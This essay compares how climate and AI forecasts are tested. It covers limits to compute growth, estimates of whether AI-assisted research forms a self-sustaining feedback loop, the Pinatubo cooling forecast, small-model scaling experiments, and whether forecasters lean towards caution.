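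The growth of reinforcement learning may also have sped up progress only temporarily. If it uses 1% of a developer's training compute and grows 40-fold a year while the total grows fourfold, it will use all of the compute after two years, and from then on it can't grow faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January update, predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. It adds that the expansion in chips can't continue much beyond 2030, because it would cost trillions of dollars.

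Power and data could become limits earlier. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also cite an argument that most of what looks like better algorithms is really better data. If so, some gains may be hard to repeat, because AI developers can filter bad text out of a collection only once. But they can keep making new practice problems for reinforcement learning, and AI systems could help.

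The measurements do not yet show a slowdown. The ECI was still rising at about 14 points a year in September 2026. But Ord's forecast is for 2027 onwards, so the data so far cannot count against it.

### AI systems that speed up AI research

AI could also change the trend by helping to develop its successors. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its programming tool, Claude Code. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, reports that Anthropic's systems completed 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 with only general direction from people, up from 1% in March. It also reports that OpenAI's systems regularly complete research tasks that would take the company's staff days. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in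 six months.

These figures measure how much companies use AI, not how much faster they progress. Staff estimates have the same problem. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered informal polls with little thought and because one person's speed does not carry over to the whole company. METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

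The best outside evidence is METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

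The investigators used results from unreleased models, which may be why outsiders had seen less acceleration. But their estimate relies on an index of easily checked tasks, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the cuts by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research, but finds it hard to say by how much.

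Cunningham and colleagues ask when such a loop would sustain itself, so that progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

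They put the first factor at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They put the third at 6.5, the number of points that a model gains when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. For the product of the three to reach 1, the second factor must be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. They estimate it from the 16-point gap between the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and the fourfold increase in productivity that Anthropic's engineers reported over roughly the same period. That works out to 9% per point, which is below the threshold and probably an overestimate.

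With these numbers, a 10% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 6%, then 3%, and so on, until the loop stops at a total of about 24%, or 2.4 times the original improvement. Anthropic's pace could therefore double without the loop sustaining itself.

The conclusion depends heavily on the first factor. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop already sustains itself. But research effort has probably grown faster too, given how much compute OpenAI now uses to run its own coding models, and that would raise the threshold again. In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR call the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

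A loop can also stall because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost £50, and AI cuts the cost of one to £5. The total falls from £100 to £55, and it would still be £50 if that process became free. Similarly, AI may improve quickly at research tasks that a program can check, but not get much better at choosing what to research.

Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each improvement makes the next one harder, and in September there was no sign that progress was accelerating. METR's report has since weakened the last of these reasons, at least for checkable tasks at one company, but it does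 not settle the argument about diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also make that argument, after finding that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before.

The loop follows the same formula as climate feedbacks, in which the original effect is divided by 1 − f, where f is the strength of the feedback. A climate sensitivity of 2.5 to 4 °C corresponds to an f between about 0.5 and 0.7. For AI, Naam's estimate corresponds to an f of 0.1 to 0.2, and Cunningham and colleagues' to about 0.6. With tenfold growth in algorithmic efficiency and no other change, f would be about 1.2, and the total effect would no longer be finite. Climate scientists took four decades to halve their range for a feedback that changes slowly, whereas the AI feedback has been getting stronger, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

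## How a forecast can be tested, and how long it takes

If someone projects warming of 0.3 °C per decade and the true rate is 0.2 °C, it will take about two decades of temperature measurements to detect the error. The error could show in little more than a year if someone expects AI time horizons to double every seven months and they double every four. Faster checks help AI forecasters correct themselves, but they test only forecasts about the near future.

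### One planet and no control

To test a drug, doctors give it to one group of patients and not to another. To run the same kind of test, climate scientists would need a second Earth on which nobody burned coal or oil. They can run a model with and without extra CO2, but then the control exists only inside the model they want to test. They therefore look for other occasions when something changed the climate by a known amount.

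Researchers can test a climate model by checking whether it makes the last ice age about as cold as it really was. At the height of that ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the air held roughly 190 ppm of CO2, compared with 280 ppm before industrialisation. The formula for CO2 gives a forcing of 5.35 × ln(190 ÷ 280), or −2.1 W/m². The change was large and lasted long enough for the ocean to adjust. But researchers have to infer the temperature from evidence such as the chemistry of old shells, and estimate how much sunlight the ice sheets reflected.

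Climate models can be tested against the seasons, which bring a large, well-measured change every year. In *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation*, Sato, Ruedy and colleagues (1996) compared a NASA model with observed summers and winters. The model produced the broad patterns, but it was much too warm over Canada in winter, and in the northern summer it put the western Pacific's rain belt about 15 degrees too far south. Seasonal tests can expose such faults, but they are weaker evidence about global warming because, as Soden, Wetherald and colleagues point out in *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo*, seasonal changes differ in cause and character from the more uniform effect of CO2. Modellers also know what the seasons look like before they tune their models.

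A large volcanic eruption is a closer substitute, because it changes the energy balance of nearly the whole planet within months.

### The Pinatubo forecast

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991 and put 20 to 30 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *`Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie*. The gas formed droplets of sulphuric acid, which reflect sunlight. James Hansen's group at NASA estimated from early data that the forcing would be about 1.7 times that of El Chichón, a Mexican volcano that erupted in 1982. The group ran this estimate through the model it had used for its 1988 projection.

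Hansen, Lacis and colleagues published the forecast in *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (1992), before the cooling peaked. They expected the cooling to overwhelm the warming from a developing El Niño by mid-1992. That June, before the outcome was known, Hansen called the eruption "an acid test" of his ability to simulate the climate.

| | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest cooling at the surface | About 0.5 °C | 0.4 to 0.5 °C |
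| Time of greatest cooling | Late 1992 | Mid to late 1992 |
| Stratosphere | A few degrees warmer, briefly | A few degrees warmer, for longer |
| Later 1990s | Return to record warmth | Record warmth in 1998 |

Sato and colleagues report the higher figure for observed cooling, as do Parker, Wilson and colleagues in *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures*. *FIRE and MUD*, a US Geological Survey volume on the eruption, gives the lower one.

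The model was somewhat too cold on average. Its largest errors came in the first three months of 1992 and of 1993, when the world was about 0.4 °C warmer than forecast. Parker and colleagues attribute this to wind changes that warmed the northern continents. The stratosphere stayed warm for longer than forecast because the droplets grew for about a year. Hansen's group had assumed that they would soon shrink, as they had after El Chichón.

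This was a genuine forecast, and the cooling was several times larger than the usual fluctuation from year to year, so the result was clear within 18 months. But it covered only one eruption. Sato and colleagues averaged the cooling after the five eruptions since about 1880 that had dimmed sunlight most, including Pinatubo, and found a peak of 0.25 ± 0.1 °C. Models typically gave about 0.5 °C for eruptions of that size. The older measurements are poor, and nobody knows the forcing from those eruptions well, but the comparison suggests that models may exaggerate volcanic cooling.

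Pinatubo was also a weak test of equilibrium climate sensitivity. The droplets cleared before the ocean could adjust, so models with sensitivities of 2.5 °C and 4 °C could both have produced reasonable forecasts. *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a news item in *Science*, claimed only that the result validated "at least one component" of the models.

The eruption was a better test of the water vapour feedback. In 2002 Soden and colleagues simulated the eruption with and without this feedback and compared the average cooling of the lower atmosphere from June 1991 to December 1995.

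| | Average cooling |
|---|---|
| Observed | 0.30 °C |
| Model with the water vapour feedback | 0.31 °C |
| Model without it | 0.19 °C |

Satellites also recorded a fall of about 3% in the air's water vapour, close to the model's result. Another feedback of the same strength could have produced the extra cooling, but it would not explain why the air dried as it did in the model. The researchers made this comparison after the event, and they specified the clouds instead of letting the model change them. The result therefore supports Manabe and Wetherald's treatment of humidity but does not test cloud feedbacks, the main source of disagreement over sensitivity.

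### What small AI models can show

AI developers can train hundreds of small models and change one thing at a time, but it is hard to know whether the results will hold for a large model. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on models with up to 268 million.

They found a law only when they searched thoroughly for good training settings, such as the learning rate. With four random combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no regular curve. With 64 the curve was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need a longer search because fewer combinations suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A random search would therefore need 37 attempts at the smaller size and ten at the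 larger for a 95% chance of finding a good combination. Poor settings may explain many earlier failures of small experiments.

The law worked for models about eight times as large as the largest one used to fit it. Longer extrapolations were unreliable. When the researchers repeated the fit with different samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart at larger sizes, because each sample gave a different estimate of the floor.

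Even the ranking of two methods can depend on that estimate. Language models contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them to keep training stable. Designers can place these layers after each main step of the calculation (post-norm) or before it (pre-norm), and the field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. Lourie and colleagues compared the two in about 1,500 small runs, which together used about as much compute as five runs with a billion parameters. Pre-norm did better over the sizes they tested. When they extended the curves, post-norm eventually overtook it if each design had its own floor, but not if they shared one. They favoured pre-norm, partly because it was easier to tune, but they already knew that the field had chosen it.

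Other rankings have reversed in practice. Training on written instructions made Google's smaller models worse and helped only much larger ones, so a developer who had tested it only on the smaller models would have abandoned it. Lourie and colleagues also warn that their approach is for comparing designs, not training data, because it relies on the assumption that models with equal loss have equal abilities, which stops being true when the data change.

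Small models succeed at some tasks too rarely for any experiment to measure. If a model fails all of 1,000 attempts at a task, its success rate is probably below 0.3%, but it could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. Depending on which it is, the model could need very different amounts of further compute to become useful. Reinforcement learning also needs some correct answers to learn from, so it would look useless on a small model that never succeeds, even if it worked well on a large one.

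### How long a warming trend takes to show

Suppose the temperature follows a straight line plus random noise of about 0.1 °C a year, and one year's noise has no effect on the next. The standard error of the trend is the typical size of the error that chance causes. After n years it is

standard error per year = 0.1 ÷ √(n × (n² − 1) ÷ 12)

| Years of data | Standard error (°C per decade) |
|---|---|
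| 10 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 0.06 |
| 17 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 0.02 |

Researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they rule out chance. After ten years, two standard errors come to 0.22 °C per decade, about as much as the warming itself. This is why Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their count. Telling a trend of 0.2 °C per decade from one of 0.3 °C requires a standard error of 0.05 °C, which takes 17 years of data. Even then, the measured difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Raising the chance of detecting a real difference to 80% takes about 21 years.

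In real temperature records, one year's departure from the trend also partly carries over into the next, because the ocean holds heat and an El Niño can affect two calendar years. If half of it carried over (an illustrative figure), the wait would grow from 17 years to about 23.

Researchers can shorten the wait by removing known fluctuations, as Foster and Rahmstorf did. Halving the noise would cut the 17 years to 11, although the adjustment adds some uncertainty. Noise also helps explain why the acceleration that Lenssen found in climate models would be hard to see in a single record. The models' average rate of warming rose by 0.12 °C per decade between two 13-year periods, which is only slightly more than the standard error of such a difference, about 0.10.

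### How long an AI trend takes to show

AI trends separate much faster because growth compounds.

| Time elapsed | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8-fold | 3.3-fold | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 64-fold | 11-fold | 5.9 |
| 3 years | 512-fold | 35-fold | 14.5 |

The measurements are imprecise, though. In January 2026 METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5 (95% range 117 to 480) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (95% range 170 to 729). Each estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction. Growth is the ratio of two such estimates, so if their errors are independent, it could be wrong by a factor of about 2.8. With that much error, it takes slightly more than a year to tell the two trends apart, and 14 months is enough.

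In practice the wait could be shorter. Comparisons between models are a bit more precise than the separate ranges suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks (METR, 2026). Researchers can also fit a trend to many models. METR's fit to models released since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days, with a range of 107 to 161. If that range is right, it rules out a doubling time of seven months (213 days).

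That range accounts for chance but not for every fault in the tasks. METR's older set of tasks gave 165 days for the same period, with a range of 129 to 211, which only just excludes seven months. METR has also timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. According to the note, if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

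The wait also grows as models approach the limit of the test, because the measurements become less precise. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, a factor of 11. With one measurement that imprecise and one like GPT-5's, it would take about 19 months to tell the two trends apart. In climate science, by contrast, each added year makes the estimate of a steady trend more precise.

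### What quick checks are worth

AI forecasters can find out within months that they were wrong. Using data up to April 2026, researchers forecast that the time horizon of models answering without written reasoning could exceed seven minutes by 2028, and put it at 30 minutes for 2030. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably reached 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. The forecasters can now correct their trend long before anyone has to rely on the 2030 figure.

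Quick checks can also confirm a tentative finding. When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, it said the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that this estimate rested on only six data points. Ten months later, METR used a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024.

A forecast that passes such checks can still be wrong about the distant future, because different curves can stay close for years before they separate. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's data. One is the usual exponential, two (a quadratic and a power law) allow growth to keep speeding up, and the fourth levels off. All four fit about equally well. The table shows when each curve reaches a time horizon of one month and one of 125 years, with 95% ranges in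 brackets.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

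The exponential and quadratic dates differ by ten months for the first threshold and 31 months for the second. The ranges are also too narrow, because the analysis treats the human working times as exact.

The evidence for levelling off is disputed. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data do not support exponential growth even over short periods. METR replies that it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The second point is a good reason not to trust any particular estimate, but it also means that METR's data cannot rule out a ceiling.

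Long forecasts can also depend on quantities that present data hardly constrain. METR's note gives an example from the AI Futures Project's model, in which one number sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Changing that number moves the date when AI can take over programming from 2028 to 2050.

Frequent checks on AI forecasts are very useful to someone planning for next year, but much less useful to someone deciding whether to build a power station that will take a decade to finish. Similarly, testing a drug on 10,000 patients for one year each can reveal common side effects quickly, but not one that takes ten years to develop.

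### How many independent tests there have been

The 17 climate projections that Hausfather and colleagues reviewed cover overlapping years on one planet. The period from 1970 to 2025 contains about three separate stretches of 17 years, or two of 23, so the rate of warming has had two or three independent tests. Pinatubo, the cooling of the upper atmosphere and the 1989 map of regional warming add other kinds of test. Because the physics does not change, a success in 1992 is still evidence for a projection for 2050.

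AI researchers have run far more tests, but many of them overlap too. METR added new models to its tracker on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026, or about once a month. Developers build these models with similar methods and data, so one new technique can raise all their scores together. The tasks also overlap. METR (2026) describes its set as about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. The results are good evidence about the methods of 2025 and 2026, but much weaker evidence about the methods developers will use in 2036.

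Nobody has yet completed a ten-year test of a forecast based on the scaling laws for language models, because Kaplan and colleagues published those laws only in 2020. Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions failed, but they had no measured trend to extend.

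## Whether forecasters lean towards caution

IPCC reports have underestimated how much the ice sheets would add to sea level, and forecasters in 2021 and 2022 expected too little progress in AI. But projections of global temperature have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low, and so have AI forecasts over a longer period. A forecaster who adjusts for the errors of one period can easily make the next forecast worse.

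### The "least drama" argument

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists tend to understate their findings, though critics often accuse them of exaggerating. They call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They use "caution" to mean a preference for the less alarming estimate. This differs from the everyday sense, in which an engineer who overestimates the load on a bridge is being cautious.

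They trace this preference partly to the culture of science. Researchers value restraint, so they demand stronger evidence for a startling claim than for an unremarkable one. Standard statistical tests have a similar effect because they limit false alarms more strictly than missed effects. In large assessments, many authors also have to agree on one text, so extreme possibilities tend to be left out.

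Scientists may also fear public attack. In January 1992 NASA researchers found high levels of an ozone-destroying chlorine compound over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole could open that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell".

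Brysse and colleagues do not think such attacks are the main cause. They see the same reluctance in the 1980s debate over whether a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, in which no industry or political party had a stake.

### Sea level

In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. Part of the gap came from the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica. Modellers could calculate surface melting fairly well, but not how fast glaciers would slide into the sea. By the IPCC's 2007 report, parts of the West Antarctic ice were changing much faster than in the models. The IPCC had no method it trusted for projecting a further speed-up in ice flow, so it left this out of its main range and said so in the text.

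Garner, Weiss and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections*, collected 74 studies and compared them with the IPCC's ranges.

| IPCC report | Projected rise this century (m) | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.31–1.10 | Extremes across all scenarios |
| 1995 | 0.13–0.94 | Extremes across all scenarios |
| 2001 | 0.09–0.88 | Extremes across all scenarios |
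| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 | 5% to 95% range across scenarios |
| 2013 | 0.26–0.82 | At least a 66% chance |

The 2013 report's range is higher mainly because it included faster ice flow. Outside the IPCC, the highest estimates in individual studies fell from 1.3–1.8 m in the 1980s to 0.6–0.9 m in 2007, then spread out to 0.5–2.5 m after 2013. Researchers had apparently become confident too early. In its 2021 report, the IPCC could not rule out a rise of more than 15 m by 2300 under very high emissions, according to *Illustrative Multi Centennial Projections of Global Mean Sea Level Rise* (Turner et al., 2023).

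Garner and colleagues conclude that the IPCC does err towards least drama, because most studies of sea level rise under high emissions have upper estimates above the IPCC's. However, this compares forecasts with other forecasts, and their upper estimates are not always the same percentile. For high emissions, the IPCC's 2013 report gave a likely range of 0.52 to 0.98 m by 2100. The top of that range is roughly the 83rd percentile, while many studies report the 95th. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the IPCC's 95th percentile would be about 1.15 m. That accounts for some of the difference, but not for estimates of 2 m or more.

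The IPCC's record looks better when its projections are compared with the actual rise in sea level. Its 1995 report, published in 1996, projected a rise of almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and the sea rose by 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The projection underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated the other contributions by at least 1 cm. The IPCC was clearly too cautious about ice sheets, but other errors in the 1995 report offset most of that underestimate.

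### Arctic sea ice

In September 2007 Arctic sea ice fell to a record low, after retreating faster than in any of the models the IPCC had just assessed. It reached another record low in 2012, the year before Brysse and colleagues published their paper. Some scientists concluded that the Arctic could have ice-free summers before 2020. Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, writes that two of the best-known forecasts extended an exponential curve, with no physical basis.

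The loss then slowed. According to *Enhanced simulated early 21st century Arctic sea ice loss*, September ice shrank by 13.3% per decade from 1993 to 2006 and by 4.0% per decade from 2007 to 2020. A forecaster who extended the first trend in a straight line would have expected a loss of about 19% over the second period, but the later trend implies a loss of about 6%. England (2025), in *Why the recent slowdown in Arctic sea ice loss is only temporary*, found no statistically significant decline for about 20 years. Climate models also produce pauses like this, and England et al. (2025) estimate that the current one could last another five to ten years.

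Newer models come closer to the long-term trend. The CMIP6 models simulate an average loss of 11% of September ice area per decade, compared with 13% in observations, according to RealClimate (2025). But most models can match the observed loss only if they also simulate too much warming. This suggests that they still underestimate how much ice melts for each degree of warming.

Chance makes this hard to confirm. *The first ice-free day in the Arctic Ocean could occur before 2030* reports that the date of the first ice-free day can differ by up to 58 years between runs of one model under the same forcing. The choice of end year matters too. Chan, Silvano and Josey (2026) show in *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline* that the 20-year decline in winter ice stopped being statistically significant in the early 2020s, but became significant again after record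 lows in 2025 and 2026.

### Errors in the other direction

The models made the opposite error around Antarctica, where sea ice expanded slightly for decades after 1979 while most models simulated a significant decrease (*Large-scale sea ice–Surface temperature variability linked to Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*). Rapid losses in the past decade have brought the observed trend back into line with the models, according to research that Roach and Polvani (2026) cite.

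Projections of global temperature have not been consistently too high or too low. Of the 17 that Hausfather and colleagues tested, four were too high and three were too low. The newest generation of climate models simulates warming that is too fast on average.

Some of the evidence for the "least drama" argument also looks weaker now. Brysse and colleagues cited CO2 emissions close to the IPCC's highest scenarios as an example of underestimation, but emissions then grew more slowly, and scenario builders now consider the old high-end scenario implausible. They also suggested that the IPCC had paid too little attention to an experiment that put the chance of more than 8 °C of warming from doubled CO2 at nearly 5%. In 2021, the IPCC lowered the top of its likely range for warming from doubled CO2 from 4.5 to 4 °C.

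Schmidt calls the case for a general bias "weak tea". He thinks the failures show that scientists prefer what they can calculate to what they can only describe. A climate scientist who signed as Stefan replied under the article that people who have always lived in a stable world find it hard to imagine a very different one. He added that colleagues ridicule those who make dramatic predictions.

If scientists avoid drama, their estimates should be too low on most alarming questions. If they instead leave out what they cannot calculate, their estimates should be too low only where the missing process makes the outcome worse, as faster ice flow does. The record is mixed, which fits omission better than avoidance of drama, though it doesn't rule out some reticence.

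### The direction of error in AI forecasts

For AI, the equivalent of caution is expecting slow progress. The table shows how the main groups of forecasts turned out.

| Forecasters and date | Subject | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI pioneers, 1957–1970 | When machines would match people | Expected it too soon |
| Contest forecasters, 2021 | Mathematics and exam scores in 2022 | Far too low |
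| Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | Four AI results by 2025 | Too low, superforecasters more so |
| The same people | Green technology in 2024 | Too optimistic |
| Survey respondents, late 2024 | Five benchmarks in 2025 | Two close, two too low, one too high |
| The same respondents | AI companies' revenue | Too low |
| The same respondents | Public concern about technology | Too high |
| Writers of *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Overall progress in 2025 | Expected it too soon |

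Ajeya Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly all the benchmarks other than FrontierMath, and far too low on revenue. People often say that forecasters make the opposite mistakes, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating AI's usefulness. The FrontierMath score jumped from about 2% to 24% about a week after her forecast. She expected the AI companies' revenue to reach about $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. Part of that error came from the survey's starting figure, which was too low. With the corrected figure, the same growth would have given about $24 billion.

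Revenue is only one sign of usefulness, and AI systems still succeed much less often on companies' own research tasks than their benchmark scores would suggest. People who doubted that high scores would carry over to ordinary work were therefore partly right.

### Why AI forecasters err

Erdil blames many underestimates on anchoring, which means starting from what AI can do now and adjusting too little. In an influential economics paper of 2013, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in rules. A few years later, a popular book described AI as a technology for making predictions, just before systems that generate text and images took over. Erdil sees the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu assumed that language models could affect about 20% of work, that automating 23% of this would pay, and that doing so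 would cut its cost by about 15%:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 = 0.007

This gives a 0.7% increase in economic output over ten years. Erdil thinks that is reasonable for a slightly better version of today's systems, but not for systems that can do new kinds of work. The ten years are not over, so nobody yet knows who is right.

Distrust of exponential growth could have a similar effect. If a company's revenue rises from $2 billion to $6 billion in a year, someone who expects the same increase again will forecast $10 billion, while someone who expects revenue to triple again will forecast $18 billion. But the 2025 survey respondents expected revenue to double or triple, so they accepted exponential growth but underestimated its rate. Scientists who trusted an exponential curve in their Arctic forecasts were wrong.

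The wording of a question can also make forecasters look cautious. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. She defined this as progress slowing by less than 25% if the leading company dismissed all its technical staff, and called the threshold "pretty arbitrary". A threshold of 50% would be easier to meet, so the same expectations about AI should have led her to give a higher probability.

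Incentives could push forecasts either way. AI companies attract investors by promising rapid progress, but they may also want to reassure regulators about the dangers. Neither motive explains why participants in the 2022 tournament expected too little progress, since the tournament rewarded them for accuracy and didn't require them to agree on a joint text. Anchoring is a more plausible explanation than fear of criticism, although it doesn't explain why the same people were too optimistic about green technology.

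### Correcting for a known lean

The obvious correction is to adjust new forecasts by the amount past ones missed. In 2022 the contest forecasters underestimated scores on the MMLU exam questions by about 11 points. The table adds 11 points to the median forecast for each of the four 2025 benchmarks scored in percentages.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Original error | Error after adding 11 points |
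|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 too high | 18.1 too high |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 20.0 too low | 9.0 too low |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 too low | 1.6 too low |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 too low | 10.3 too high |
| Average size of error | | | 10.1 | 9.8 |

The correction reduces the error on two benchmarks, increases it on two and leaves the average almost unchanged. The contest forecasters' error on MATH was even larger. Adding 24 points (the average of the MATH and MMLU errors) and capping scores at 100% would raise the average error to more than 14 points.

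Sea-level projections have the same problem. The observed rise was at least 65% faster than the 2001 report projected. Raising the 1995 report's projection of 8 cm by 65% would have given about 13 cm, much further from the actual rise of 9 cm.

It takes many errors to show that forecasters lean one way. If they are equally likely to miss high or low, five independent errors will all fall on the same side one time in 16. The AI errors of 2022 were not independent, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. Forecasters who learn of a lean may also change their methods, so the old correction no longer applies. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on most benchmarks, but by August 2026 she thought AI was running ahead of her forecasts for 2026. Lowering her 2026 forecasts to make up for 2025 would have made them less accurate.

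A correction is more likely to last if it adds a cause that earlier forecasts left out. The IPCC did this in 2013 when it added faster ice flow instead of raising every estimate by a fixed percentage. Steinhardt could do the same for AI, since he found that his forecast of MATH scores left out the effect of training larger models on more data. If forecasters know the direction of a missing effect but cannot calculate its size, they can widen the range in that direction and keep the central estimate unchanged.
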